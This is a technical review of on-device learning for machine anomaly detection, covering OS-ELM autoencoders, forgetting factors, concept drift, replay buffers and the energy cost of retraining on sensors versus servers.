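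Once the detector is running, the division could fail if 1 + hPhᵀ came close to zero. ONLAD therefore skips any reading for which this number falls below a small limit, 0.0001 in the hardware version. The published loop makes this check before it computes the anomaly score, so a skipped reading also gets no score. Tsukada and Matsutani prove that hPhᵀ is always positive in exact arithmetic, which keeps the denominator above 1. Their proof covers OS-ELM without forgetting, but multiplying K by a positive number doesn't affect the argument. A denominator below 1 therefore indicates rounding errors, which are already large by the time it reaches 0.0001.

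Rounding matters more on chips that lack floating-point hardware and store numbers with a fixed number of digits. Tsukada and Matsutani first chose the number of digits from simulated data and added a spare bit. This worked without error on three datasets. On the other two, 2.9 and 4.2 per cent of operations produced numbers outside the available range, because a few early overflows carried over into later updates. Calculating the ranges mathematically removed all overflows but used up to 1.5 times as much memory. This calculation assumes the ranges do not widen after the first update, which held in their experiments without forgetting.

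With forgetting, the ranges can widen. Each step divides P by f², and the new reading shrinks P only in the directions that the reading contains. If a fan runs at constant speed for days, its spectra vary in only a few directions. In a direction with no new information, f = 0.99 doubles P every 35 readings and multiplies it by about 500 million after 1,000. Control engineers call this covariance windup, and Lai and Bernstein note that it makes the estimates very sensitive to measurement noise. Real vibration has some noise in every direction, which limits the growth, but P can still become large.

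After windup, the first reading from a new fault would set off the alarm, but the second might already look normal to the detector. One update removes a share q/(1 + q) of the reconstruction error on the reading it learns from, where q = hPhᵀ/f² and P is the table before the update. If q is 99, one update removes 99 per cent of the error. A new fault is likely to produce hidden values in a direction that the healthy fan never used, which is where P has grown most.

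Lai and Bernstein's remedy applies forgetting only in the directions where the current reading adds information. They prove that P then stays between fixed bounds, even if the readings lack variety. Simpler remedies are to reset P from time to time or to vary the forgetting factor. FP-ELM's penalty on large weights also limits the inverse, but it requires the matrix inversion that ONLAD was designed to avoid.

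### Accuracy without drift

Tsukada and colleagues tested ONLAD on five public classification datasets: pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST), motion data from smartphones (Smartphone HAR), measurements from electric drives (Drive Diagnosis) and features of printed letters (Letter Recognition). None is an anomaly-detection dataset, so the researchers treated one class as normal and the others as anomalies.

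The first test has no drift. The model trains on 80 per cent of the examples of one class, such as the digit 3. It then scores the remaining 3s mixed with examples of other digits, with one other digit for every ten 3s. Each class is used in turn as the normal one, and the table gives the average AUC over all classes and 50 trials. The comparison models are three-layer and five-layer autoencoders trained with backpropagation.

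| Dataset | ONLAD | Three-layer autoencoder | Five-layer autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 0.905 | 0.925 | 0.913 |
| MNIST | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Smartphone HAR | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.910 |
| Drive Diagnosis | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Letter Recognition | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.985 |

ONLAD's AUC is mostly 0.01 to 0.03 below that of the backpropagation autoencoders, and slightly higher on the smartphone data. So the random hidden layer lowers accuracy only slightly here, and ONLAD trains in one pass through the data with an equal or smaller network. Dropping FP-ELM's penalty changed the AUC by at most 0.004.

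### Accuracy when the normal class keeps changing

In the second test, the normal class changes repeatedly. The model first trains on a small set of examples of one class, such as the digit 2. It then receives a stream of 2s with anomalies mixed in, then a stream in which 0 is the normal digit, and so on until every digit has been the normal one. The model scores each reading and immediately trains on it. The researchers compute one AUC from all the scores and average it over 50 trials.

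The table also lists the number of hidden nodes in ONLAD and the memory that follows from the chosen forgetting factor. "No forgetting" refers to the same network with f = 1.

| Dataset | Hidden nodes | Readings remembered | No forgetting | ONLAD | Three-layer autoencoder | Five-layer autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 64 | 50 | 0.575 | 0.869 | 0.685 | 0.697 |
| MNIST | 64 | 50 | 0.591 | 0.899 | 0.787 | 0.755 |
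| Smartphone HAR | 16 | 17 | 0.558 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
| Drive Diagnosis | 16 | 50 | 0.552 | 0.786 | 0.744 | 0.853 |
| Letter Recognition | 8 | 10 | 0.548 | 0.882 | 0.737 | 0.788 |

The AUC is little better than chance without forgetting and 0.78 to 0.90 with it. The backpropagation autoencoders fall between these two results on three datasets. Catastrophic forgetting helps them here, but no single setting controls how fast they forget.

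Drive Diagnosis is the clear exception. The five-layer autoencoder reaches 0.853 there and ONLAD only 0.786, a larger gap than any in the test without drift. The random hidden layer probably doesn't cause this gap, because an FP-ELM autoencoder with the same 16 hidden nodes reaches 0.849. The FP-ELM autoencoder differs from ONLAD only in its penalty on large weights and its forgetting factor of 0.97 instead of 0.99. A memory of 17 readings barely determines 16 weights for each output, and the penalty may make such a short memory usable.

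The test favors models that forget. By the time the last digit becomes normal, the other nine have each been normal and are now anomalies, so a model that remembers them as normal will miss them. This is concept drift in the narrow sense used by Pavan and colleagues, and the results may not hold for a fan that returns to its old speeds.

The chosen factors also suit this design, in which each class disappears for good. On four of the five datasets, the model's memory spans about as many readings as it has hidden nodes, which is close to the shortest memory that can still determine the output weights. The researchers tried factors from 0.95 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so they tested nothing between a memory of 50 readings and an unlimited one. They also picked the factor by its AUC on a separate stream with the same kind of changes and known anomalies, a kind of stream that a sensor on a factory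 floor does not have.

Each change in the test is complete, and the new digit then stays normal for about 3,100 readings, more than 60 times the model's memory, so the readings just after a switch have little effect on the AUC. Because the test uses AUC, it also doesn't involve the alarm threshold, which ONLAD leaves at a value the user sets.

ONLAD's published loop also trains on every reading, including those it has just flagged as anomalies. In this test, anomalies make up one reading in eleven and come from several classes, so no single kind can dominate the training. But a cracked blade would affect every reading from then on, and the model would learn to reproduce those readings. *An On-Device Federated Learning Approach for Cooperative Model Update between Edge Devices* (2020), which uses the same type of autoencoder, recommends rejecting readings with a high error before training.

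### Updating only when something changes

Later designs mostly keep ONLAD's arithmetic but switch learning off between changes in the data. The device of Sunaga and colleagues updates its weights only in train mode. *A Tiny Supervised ODL Core with Auto Data Pruning* (2024) describes an OS-ELM circuit that normally only predicts. When it detects drift, it acquires labels and trains on each reading until training is complete, then returns to predicting. That circuit recognises human activities, so it needs labels from an outside source, whereas an autoencoder uses the reading itself as its target.

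ROHM's commercial chips also separate learning from monitoring. According to EDACafe's *ROHM Develops Ultra-Low-Power, On-Device Learning Edge AI Chip*, the prototype used an algorithm by Matsutani, one of ONLAD's developers, and ROHM shrank the circuit from 5 million logic gates to 20,000. In a motor example in ROHM's *Solist-AI algorithm and learning, AxlCORE-ODL features* (2025), the chip learns the current of a healthy motor, then fixes β and scores the motor as a bearing becomes more damaged. Fixing the weights prevents windup and keeps the chip from learning the damage, but the model then stays frozen until someone restarts learning.

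In ROHM's maintenance example, the sensor learns during installation how a machine vibrates at constant speed. A single small autoencoder may not be enough for the many machines that have more than one normal speed.

### A separate autoencoder for each speed

Suppose the small network from the worked example has two normal readings, (2, 2) at one speed and (1, 3) at another. Both have a hidden value of 2, so the network has to give them the same reconstruction. The least-squares compromise is (1.5, 2.5), which gives each normal reading a score of 0.25. A faulty reading of (1.5, 2.5) gets a score of 0, so the network ranks it as more normal than either of the normal readings.

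A larger hidden layer would help, but only one layer of an OS-ELM network is trainable, which limits the patterns it can represent. Sunaga and colleagues instead use several autoencoders, as in the centroid method. The lowest reconstruction error is the anomaly score, and in train mode only the autoencoder that produced it updates its weights. In the small example, one autoencoder with β = (1, 1) and another with β = (0.5, 1.5) together reproduce both speeds exactly. The reading (1.5, 2.5) now scores 0.25, higher than the score of either normal reading.

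At the start, sequential k-means clustering sorts the readings into groups. Each autoencoder needs more normal readings than it has hidden nodes, so four autoencoders with 32 hidden nodes each need at least 132 spectra, with at least 33 from each speed.

Selective training also preserves what the device has learned about earlier conditions. While the fan runs at 1,500 revolutions per minute, only the matching autoencoder changes, and those for the other speeds keep their weights. But the number of autoencoders is fixed at four, so if a fifth normal condition appears, the device trains whichever one fits it best. That autoencoder may then no longer accurately reconstruct readings from its original speed.

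All the autoencoders share the same random input weights, but each needs its own β and P. For the fan sensor, with 256 inputs, 32 hidden nodes and four bytes per number, the memory adds up as follows.

| Part | Numbers stored | KiB |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input weights α | 256 × 32 = 8,192 | 32 |
| Four tables P | 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 | 16 |
| Four sets of output weights β | 4 × 32 × 256 = 32,768 | 128 |
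| Total | 45,056 | 176 |

This fits in the Raspberry Pi Pico's 264 KiB of memory with 88 KiB to spare. If each autoencoder had its own input weights, the total would be 272 KiB, which would not fit. Each additional autoencoder adds 36 KiB, so the Pico could hold at most six, with only 16 KiB left for everything else.

More hidden nodes also use more memory, because the size of P grows with the square of their number. Sunaga and colleagues tested accuracy on the cooling fan with four autoencoders, each with 512 inputs and 64 hidden nodes. Together these take up 733 KiB, nearly three times the Pico's memory, so their accuracy may not carry over to the smaller version that runs on the sensor.

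## Retraining without learning faults or forgetting old conditions

An autoencoder that can adapt to a ventilation fan within minutes can adapt to a cracked blade just as quickly, because it cannot tell the two apart without labels. Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025) note in *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* that models for detecting bearing faults often struggle to distinguish them from changes in load and surroundings.

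Harmless changes are usually much more common than faults, which makes constant retraining look better than it is. Suppose a machine's operating condition changes once a month and a fault develops once every four years. A device that retrains after every lasting change makes the right decision 48 times out of 49. In the remaining case, it learns to treat the fault as normal and stops detecting it, even though the factory bought the device to find faults.

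### How a slow fault escapes an adapting detector

A simple illustration shows how fast a fault can grow without setting off the alarm. Let each reading x be a single number, such as a vibration level, measured in standard deviations of normal readings. The detector keeps a baseline b and uses the gap x − b as its anomaly score. After each reading, it moves the baseline a fraction r of the way towards that reading:

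b ← b + r · (x − b)

Now suppose a fault raises each reading by d compared with the one before. The fault widens the gap by d, while each update closes a fraction r of it:

new gap = (1 − r) · old gap + d

If a fault adds d to the gap between the readings and the detector's baseline at each reading, and each update removes a fraction r of that gap, the gap stops growing at d/r. With r = 0.01 and an alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations, a fault that grows by less than 0.03 standard deviations per reading never raises an alarm. At one reading a minute, such a fault can grow by up to 43 standard deviations a day undetected.

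This calculation assumes steady fault growth, a baseline that follows every reading, a fixed threshold and units, and no random noise in the readings. With noise, some readings would exceed the threshold, but perhaps not enough for anyone to notice. If the fault grows by 1.44 standard deviations a day, the gap settles at 0.1. With normally distributed noise, the detector would raise 2.7 alarms a day instead of the usual 1.9. After a week, the vibration would be 10 standard deviations above its original level. Without noise, a frozen detector would raise the alarm after about two days.

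A sudden fault does raise an alarm, but only briefly. If the vibration jumps by 10 and stays there, the gap falls below 3 after 120 readings, or two hours, and the alarm stops. A technician who arrives the next morning sees no alarm, even though the machine is still damaged.

A slower baseline catches slower faults, but it also takes longer to accept harmless changes.

| Fraction r | Fault growth needed to raise an alarm (standard deviations a day) | Duration of false alarms after a harmless jump of 10 |
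|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 432 | 12 minutes |
| 0.01 | 43 | 2 hours |
| 0.001 | 4.3 | 20 hours |
| 0.0001 | 0.43 | 8 days |

Making r ten times smaller lets the detector catch faults that grow ten times more slowly, but makes the false alarms last ten times longer. OS-ELM with a forgetting factor f has the same tradeoff. In a network with one hidden node and a steady input, each update moves the reconstruction a fraction 1 − f² of the way to the reading, so f = 0.99 corresponds to r = 0.02. To improve one without worsening the other, the device has to choose which readings to learn from, or use other information about the machine.

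### Training only when someone has checked the machine

The safest readings to learn from are those taken just after a technician has found the machine healthy. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (2024) describes a version of ONLAD with a separate training phase, which the user starts after installation. The user runs the machine in each of its normal modes, and the device trains an additional autoencoder when it detects a new mode. The user then ends the training phase, after which the device only monitors.

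The model cannot learn a fault that begins after the training phase. But someone has to inspect the machine and run it through its modes, which may interrupt production. Any condition missing from the training phase, such as a cold winter morning, can cause false alarms until the next training session. If the inspection misses an existing fault, such as slight bearing wear that the technician cannot hear, the device learns it as normal. The same paper's experiment also showed that corrupted data during retraining can make a detector accept a fault as normal.

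OWAD, a framework for anomaly detectors in computer security (Han et al., 2023), reduces labelling work by requesting human labels only when the data have changed. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) builds on OWAD and describes the problem as normality shift, a change in the distribution of normal behaviour. When OWAD detects such a shift, it selects a small set of old and new examples that together represent the new distribution, which limits how many a person has to label. It then updates the model but penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data.

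Data from a machine may be easier to label than network traffic. A fan doesn't switch between cracked and intact from one second to the next, so a single inspection can provide the label for hundreds of spectra recorded around the same time. Each network connection needs its own label, because one can be an attack while the next is harmless.

### Skipping suspicious readings

Without a technician, a device can use its own anomaly scores to choose its training data. The simplest rule is to learn only from readings that score below the alarm threshold, which keeps the model from learning a sudden, severe fault. In the illustration, a jump of 10 leaves the baseline unchanged, and the alarm stays on until someone repairs the machine.

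The same rule stops the device from adapting to a large harmless change, as it would in the sound detector of Zewail and colleagues. It also doesn't exclude readings from slow faults, because the device accepts every reading from a fault that keeps the gap below 3.

Noise also weakens the rule. After a jump of 4, about 16 per cent of readings still fall below the threshold of 3 by chance. The device learns from these readings, so its baseline moves at about a tenth of the usual speed. Eventually the device treats the new level as normal, whatever caused the jump.

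*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to select readings. The method, RTTAD, starts from an autoencoder trained on normal data, scores a batch of unlabelled data and picks out the readings whose scores mark them as most clearly normal and most clearly anomalous. It trains the network to reconstruct the first group better and the second group worse, leaving out the doubtful readings in between, then repeats the selection with the updated model.

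Huang and colleagues tested RTTAD on 15 public datasets, about half of them medical. To create a normality shift, they sorted the normal examples into clusters and trained only on examples from the largest one. The test data contained normal examples from all the clusters and the anomalies. RTTAD had an average AUC of 0.841. The best of the other methods, which also used the test data to adjust its predictions, reached 0.807, and the best method without such adjustment reached 0.799. On a diabetes dataset, RTTAD's AUC was only 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

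These results show that selective updates can work when a batch contains both familiar and unfamiliar normal data. The task may be harder for a sensor on a fan that permanently changes speed, because every later reading comes from the unfamiliar condition. If these readings score high enough, RTTAD would treat them as anomalies and train the network to reconstruct them even worse. RTTAD also rescales scores within each batch, so if every reading in a batch came from a cracked blade, it could still pick the lowest-scoring ones as normal. A microcontroller would need a much simpler version, since RTTAD ran on a graphics card and compares readings with stored normal examples.

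Mousavipour and colleagues replaced OWAD's human labels with automatic ones. They fitted one bell curve to the scores of normal traffic and another to the scores of known attacks, then gave each new connection the label of the curve that fitted it better. On three network datasets, the F1-score was up to 11.72 per cent higher than OWAD's. But fitting the second curve requires labelled attacks, and a new sensor on a healthy fan has no labelled faults to use in their place. A new type of fault also may not fit either curve.

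### Keeping a frozen reference

A device can keep a frozen copy of the model from the last inspection alongside the model that adapts. The adapting model detects recent changes, while the frozen copy measures how much the machine has changed since that inspection. In the slow-fault illustration, the deviation from the frozen copy passes the threshold after two days, but the deviation from the adapting model never does.

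The reference model takes up little memory. For the fan autoencoder with 256 inputs and 32 hidden nodes, it needs its own output weights, which take up 32 KiB and can stay in flash. Both models can share the random input weights, so the device computes the hidden values only once. The second reconstruction adds 8,192 multiplications per reading.

Comparing the two anomaly scores gives more information than either alone.

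| Adapting model's score | Frozen reference's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The machine is running as it did at the last inspection |
| High | High | Something changed recently |
| Low | High | The adapting model has learned a change, which may be a fault |
| High | Low | The machine has returned to its old condition, which the adapting model has forgotten |

The third case requires an inspection because the scores cannot show whether the change was harmless. If a ventilation fan starts running permanently, for example, the reference score stays high and can no longer warn of a later fault. A technician has to inspect the machine and then replace the reference with the current model. Otherwise, the alarms continue and everyone soon ignores them.

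### Limiting how far the model can move

The device can also cap the total distance between the adapting model and the last confirmed one. In the illustration, this cap lets the baseline move by at most 5. The table compares this policy with the others for r = 0.01, a threshold of 3, one reading a minute and no noise.

| Policy | Slow rise of 1.44 a day | Sudden rise of 6 | Sudden rise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
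| Frozen baseline | Alarm after 2.1 days | Alarm stays on | Alarm stays on |
| Learns from every reading | No alarm | Alarm stops after 69 minutes | Alarm stops after 2 hours |
| Skips readings above the threshold | No alarm | Alarm stays on | Alarm stays on |
| Learns from every reading, but moves by at most 5 | Alarm after 5.6 days | Alarm stops after 69 minutes | Alarm stays on |

Each column applies equally to a fault and to a harmless change. The limit caps how much damage the device can learn to accept as normal, but the alarm comes later than with the frozen baseline. The device still misses any fault that stops growing before the total reaches 8, and its alarm still stays on after a larger harmless change. Choosing the limit requires some idea of how much the machine's normal readings can vary.

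A limit is harder to define for a neural network, because a small change in some weights can alter the anomaly scores more than a large change in others. OWAD accounts for this by penalising changes to important weights, but Mousavipour and colleagues warn that estimates of importance can make the gradients grow out of control and destabilise training. On a microcontroller, it may be simpler to limit how far the centroid of the training readings moves, or how much the model's scores change on a fixed set of readings.

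### Testing an update and undoing it

Such a fixed set can also test the model after each update. An engineer might store 30 healthy and 30 faulty spectra before installation, which take up 15 KiB of flash at one byte per value. The model has forgotten an old condition if the healthy spectra score above the threshold, and has learned to reproduce a fault if the faulty ones score below it. Pavan and colleagues list the inability to validate a model before it starts operating as one of the three main constraints on on-device learning, and stored readings partly remove that constraint.

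Passing this test is weak evidence that the updated model can still detect faults, though. Even if it flags all 30 faulty spectra, its true miss rate for similar faults could still be about 10 per cent, and the test provides little evidence about other kinds of fault. If the faults were recorded in a quiet room, a model that has adapted to the ventilation fan may also flag them because the fan's hum is missing. It would then pass even if it could no longer detect the fault in the new noise.

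An engineer can reduce this problem by storing the difference between a faulty spectrum and a healthy one. The device adds this difference to its recent readings and checks whether their scores rise above the threshold. This tests the model in the current noise, assuming the fault would add the same vibration now as in the recording.

If an update fails the exam, the device can restore an earlier model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats this as one of three responses to concept drift, along with retraining and alerting a person. A saved copy of the fan autoencoder needs 32 KiB, or 36 KiB if the device also saves the matrix P to resume learning. Rollback helps only if the saved model is from before the fault began. If a fault has been growing for a month, yesterday's model is almost as contaminated as today's, so the device should keep the model from the last inspection as well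 as the most recent one. If the change was harmless, restoring the old model also brings back the false alarms.

### Using speed and load to explain a change

Many machines have a controller that stores the speed or load setting. If vibration changes immediately after an operator lowers the fan speed from 2,500 to 2,000 revolutions per minute, the new setting is a likely explanation, and the device could retrain automatically. A fault is more likely if vibration changes while the setting stays the same, so the device could call a technician instead.

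Another option is to correct the readings directly by dividing all frequencies by the fan's turns per second. This puts the fan's main vibration peak at 1 at either speed, so the autoencoder has less to relearn. Some differences remain because the housing vibrates most strongly at fixed frequencies that don't change with the fan's speed.

The device can account for changes in load by learning how vibration usually varies with load and scoring only the difference between the measured and expected vibration. This requires healthy readings across the whole range of loads, and often a second sensor or a connection to the controller.

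The choice of signal matters because a fault can affect the signal too. A worn bearing may slow the fan or make the motor draw more current. If the device uses measured speed or current to explain extra vibration, it may mistake the fault for a normal change in conditions. The speed setting is safer because wear doesn't change it. But no setting on the cooling fan shows whether someone has switched on a ventilation fan nearby, and a fault can begin by coincidence just after a change of speed.

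### Forgetting an old operating condition

Catastrophic forgetting can affect even a device that learns only from healthy readings. With r = 0.01 and one reading a minute, a day at a new speed reduces the old baseline to less than a millionth of its original weight.

*Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) measured forgetting in a detector that learned to monitor three parts of a plant one after another. Its F1-score on the boiler fell from 1.000 immediately after it learned that part to 0.821 after it had learned the other two.

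The study compared several remedies by their average forgetting, which is the average drop in F1-score on each part between the end of training on that part and the end of all training. Average forgetting was 0.139 without a remedy and still 0.135 with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. SI, another method that protects weights, reduced it to 0.005 but made the detector worse at learning. The detector's F1-score on the last part, water treatment, was only 0.795.

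Experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data, reduced average forgetting to 0.009, with an average F1-score of 0.957 across the three parts. Adding elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting to zero and raised the average F1-score to 0.979. Protecting weights without replay helped little or made new learning harder, while replay alone largely prevented forgetting without making new learning much harder. The parts of the plant differ more than two speeds of one fan do, so the size of the effect may not be the same for a fan.

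### Fitting old conditions into memory

With replay, each update tries to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = (1 − w) · error on new readings + w · error on stored readings

A larger w protects performance on old conditions but slows adaptation to the new one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) also describes an online form of replay, in which the model processes each new example once and updates the buffer at every training step. This suits a sensor that cannot store its whole data stream.

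The buffer has to represent all the old conditions. Reservoir sampling, a common method, fills the buffer's k places with the first k readings. After that, the nth reading replaces a random stored one with probability k/n, so every reading so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. But if the fan spends only 2 per cent of its time at 2,500 revolutions per minute, a buffer of 100 holds about two spectra from that speed. Reserving places for each speed avoids this, provided the device knows the speed. At one byte per value, 50 spectra for each of three speeds take up 37.5 KiB.

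Russell, Wang and colleagues point out in *Mixed-Up Experience Replay for Adaptive Online Condition Monitoring* that practical systems must adapt to new conditions from unlabelled data, without advance information about when a change will occur. A device that assigns readings to the wrong condition may fill the memory reserved for an old speed with readings from a new one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* describes two ways to avoid storing full examples. The first, generative replay, uses a second model to produce artificial old examples, but that model also needs memory and training. The second stores a prototype, which is a compact summary of one class or condition, such as its centroid. For the fan, a centroid of 256 four-byte values takes only 1 KiB. It records the average spectrum but not the normal variation around it, so an autoencoder trained on centroids alone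 may flag healthy readings that differ slightly from the average.

The OS-ELM formulas offer another compact record, because all the information that the output weights need from past readings is in K and β. Suppose the device has trained one set of weights at an old speed and another at a new speed, with the same random input weights and no forgetting. It can combine them as follows:

β = (K₁ + K₂)⁻¹(K₁β₁ + K₂β₂)

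The result is the same as if the device had stored all the readings from both speeds and trained on them together. For the fan autoencoder, K and β together take 36 KiB, as much memory as 144 spectra at one byte per value. The combined record stays this size however many speeds the device adds. A separate autoencoder for each speed needs more memory but avoids a compromise between speeds.

In principle, the trained network can also serve as the store of old examples. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, reconstruct approximate old examples from the network's weights and mix them with new data. This is possible because gradient-based training leaves traces of the training examples in the weights. An earlier version (2024) cites work that recovered the entire training set of a simple two-class classifier. Janetzky and colleagues report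 large gains on public image and manufacturing data, and on machine data from Bosch. But the theory behind the reconstruction concerns classifiers trained by gradients, so it doesn't directly apply to an OS-ELM autoencoder. The reconstruction also adds computation that may be too much for a small chip.

Freezing the parameters for each old condition and adding new ones prevents forgetting completely, but memory use grows with every condition (*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). According to the same paper, replay works only if the buffer keeps enough past examples, which is difficult with many tasks and little memory.

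### What Bosch gained from continual learning

The best industrial evidence on the value of remembering old conditions comes from Feuerriegel's study of 25 product configurations at Bosch over five years, in which continual learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent. Such factories often can't keep all their sensor data and retrain on it repeatedly, because the machines produce too much.

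The continual-learning methods predicted better than fine-tuning, separate models for each configuration, online learning, and methods for adapting a model to a new domain. One possible reason they beat the separate models is that a new configuration has little data at first, so predictions for it can benefit from what the model learned on earlier ones.

The study concerns predictive maintenance models, not anomaly detectors on microcontrollers. It also combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which aims for good results under unfavourable conditions as well as average ones, so some of the gain may come from the robust optimisation. The result supports retaining what a model has learned about old conditions when those conditions still occur, but it doesn't show that a device with 264 KiB of memory could achieve the same savings.

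The order of conditions can also affect the result. In *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for continual learning in visual inspection of industrial products, performance depended on the structure of the task sequence as well as on the detector. A device that performs well when speeds alternate every hour may therefore do worse when each speed lasts for months.

Better memory can make learned faults more persistent. Suppose a device trains on readings from a cracked blade for a day before a technician replaces the blade. A model with a short memory loses the cracked pattern within hours of the repair, but a model with replay may keep it for years because the stored examples enter every later update. The next cracked blade may then raise no alarm. *InCLAD* similarly warns that continual systems can accumulate errors, and recommends human validation and regular audits on recent production data. A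 small sensor can hold new readings in a temporary buffer and move them to the permanent one only after an inspection confirms that the machine was healthy.

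## Retraining on the device, at a gateway or in the cloud

A sensor that retrains itself has very little information with which to judge its training data and its new model. A sensor can instead send its readings to a gateway, a mains-powered box on the factory site that relays radio messages to the internet. The gateway, or a cloud server behind it, then trains a new model and sends it back. Either can check much more than the sensor can, but sending readings and models over a low-power radio takes time and energy.

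### What a server can check

A server has room to store labelled recordings of faults, including faults from other factories, and can test a new model on them before release. It can keep every earlier model and show doubtful spectra to an engineer. It can also compare machines to distinguish a fault in one from a change that affects several, which a sensor can't do from its own scores alone. If 20 sensors in one hall all report higher anomaly scores within the same minute, the likely cause is something they share, such as a ventilation fan. If only one does, a fault in that machine is more likely.

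A gateway can do most of this for the machines on its own site. The readings then stay in the factory, and retraining continues when the internet connection fails. Moving the training from the cloud to the gateway doesn't save the sensor's battery, because the sensor transmits only as far as the gateway in either case. A sensor that trains locally can adapt without any connection, but nobody receives its alarms until the link returns.

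### The energy cost of sending readings

Sunaga and colleagues measured the radio of their fan sensor, which uses LoRa, a low-power technology with a range of hundreds of metres in their configuration. It draws 174 milliwatts while transmitting about 5.47 kilobits per second. Ignoring protocol overhead, sending a 1,024-byte spectrum therefore takes

(1,024 × 8 / 5,470) s × 0.174 W = 0.261 J

| What the sensor sends for each reading | Bytes | Airtime | Energy |
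|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score and best-fitting autoencoder, after local training | 20 | 0.03 s | 5 mJ |
| Spectrum, for training elsewhere | 1,024 | 1.5 s | 261 mJ |
| Raw vibration, for training elsewhere | 2,048 | 3.0 s | 521 mJ |

Local training uses energy too. On a similar fan model, Yamada and Matsutani timed a prediction at 149 milliseconds and a training step at 25 milliseconds. At the Pico's highest measured power of 117 milliwatts, the two together use about 20 millijoules. Training on a reading and sending the result therefore uses about 25 millijoules, a tenth of the energy needed to upload the spectrum.

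This comparison assumes that the sensor uploads every reading in case a server needs it later. A sensor could instead upload readings only after a technician or a drift detector triggers retraining. The next table shows what one such retraining requires with 300 spectra of 256 values. Its last column applies where radio rules allow a device to transmit for at most 1 per cent of the time, as in some licence-free bands.

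| Step | Data sent | Airtime | Energy used by the sensor | Duration under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train locally | none | none | 6 J | – |
| Upload the spectra, four bytes per value | 300 KiB | 7.5 minutes | 78 J | 12.5 hours |
| Upload the spectra, one byte per value | 75 KiB | 1.9 minutes | 20 J | 3.1 hours |
| Receive a new model with four autoencoders | 176 KiB | 4.4 minutes | depends on the receiver | 7.3 hours |

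Local training saves about 72 joules compared with the full upload. The Pico draws 6.9 milliwatts in deep sleep, so it uses more than that in three hours. If it retrains once a month, the saving is under half a per cent of the energy it uses in deep sleep. The same 72 joules would matter much more on a chip that draws a few microwatts in sleep.

Frequent uploads use a significant amount of energy. Sending one spectrum a minute takes 375 joules a day, compared with about 600 joules for a day of sleep. Sunaga and colleagues likewise found little difference between local and remote training at one reading an hour, but a growing advantage for local training at one a minute or more. Saving energy is therefore a strong reason to train locally if a sensor learns from a continuous stream, but a weak one if it retrains only a few times a year.

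### Delay, and the trip back

A sensor that takes one reading a second can collect 300 training readings in five minutes, and the new model is ready almost as soon as the last one arrives. A technician can wait beside the machine and check the result. If a server does the retraining, uploading the readings and returning the model take about 12 minutes of airtime, which stretches to about 20 hours if transmissions are limited to 1 per cent of the time. Until the new model arrives, the old one keeps raising false alarms or missing faults.

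Sending a retrained model back to a sensor is easy to overlook because the gateway does most of the transmitting. But the gateway shares its airtime among all its sensors, so sending a different 176 KiB model to each of 100 sensors over one limited channel takes a month.

A server needs to send only the output weights of each OS-ELM autoencoder, because the sensor already has the fixed input weights and needs the matrix P only if it will continue training. Each autoencoder has 32 KiB of output weights, which take 48 seconds to send, or 80 minutes with the limit applied.

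Long transfers also fail more often. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* describes battery-free sensors, which run on harvested energy and often lose power. With one update method, restarting an interrupted update for a small image network took about 67.5 millijoules because the device had to collect all the new code again. A method that saves partial updates and installs them in small pieces needed about 2.5 millijoules.

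A server can run some checks without the readings. To compare machines, it needs only their anomaly scores, which the sensors already transmit. A sensor could therefore report a change, wait for the server to check whether its neighbours had changed too, and train locally if they had. It could also send the output weights of its new autoencoder, using about 8 joules, to a server that holds the same input weights and a collection of labelled faults. The server would test the model and reply with a few bytes. This would take about a tenth of the energy of uploading the spectra, but the test's reliability would depend on how closely the stored faults match the machine's current surroundings.

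A faster link or a sensor wired to the mains removes most of these drawbacks. A factory then has less reason to retrain models away from the server, which has labelled faults and can test a model before release.

### Letting the device choose what to upload

*Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* describes OCLADS, a system in which a device selects data and a nearby server updates the model. The device is a microcontroller with a camera and a small image classifier. It uploads everything for the first ten rounds and only selected data after that.

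1. The device classifies a batch of 64 images. It uploads every image to which the model gives an anomaly probability of at least 0.25, or the 15 with the highest probabilities if fewer qualify.
2. The server adds these images to a store of up to 3,000 and trains its own copy of the model on old and new images together.
3. The server tests whether the distribution has shifted since the previous batch. It scores both batches with a separate model trained on earlier data and measures how much the two distributions of scores differ. It then shuffles the images between the batches many times to find out how often chance produces a difference at least as large.
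4. If the probability of so large a difference is at most 5 per cent, the server sends the updated model to the device. Otherwise the device keeps the old one.

The experiments used two public image collections, with cats as the anomaly in one (CIFAR-10) and the digit 1 in the other (SVHN). The researchers simulated drift by adding noise, fog, frost or extra brightness to whole batches.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
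|---|---|---|
| Batches | 755 | 997 |
| Real shifts | 54 | 73 |
| Shifts detected | 39 | 51 |
| Shifts missed | 15 | 22 |
| False signals | 35 | 47 |
| Models sent to the device | 74 | 98 |

The device received a new model after about a tenth of the batches, and its F1-score was comparable to that of a device that received one after every batch. The same number of updates at random times gave worse results. With perfect shift detection, the device would have needed a new model after about 7 per cent of batches for similar performance. False signals occurred on 35 of the 701 CIFAR-10 batches without a shift, or 5 per cent, as expected from the 5 per cent setting. A stricter setting would cause fewer needless updates but miss more shifts.

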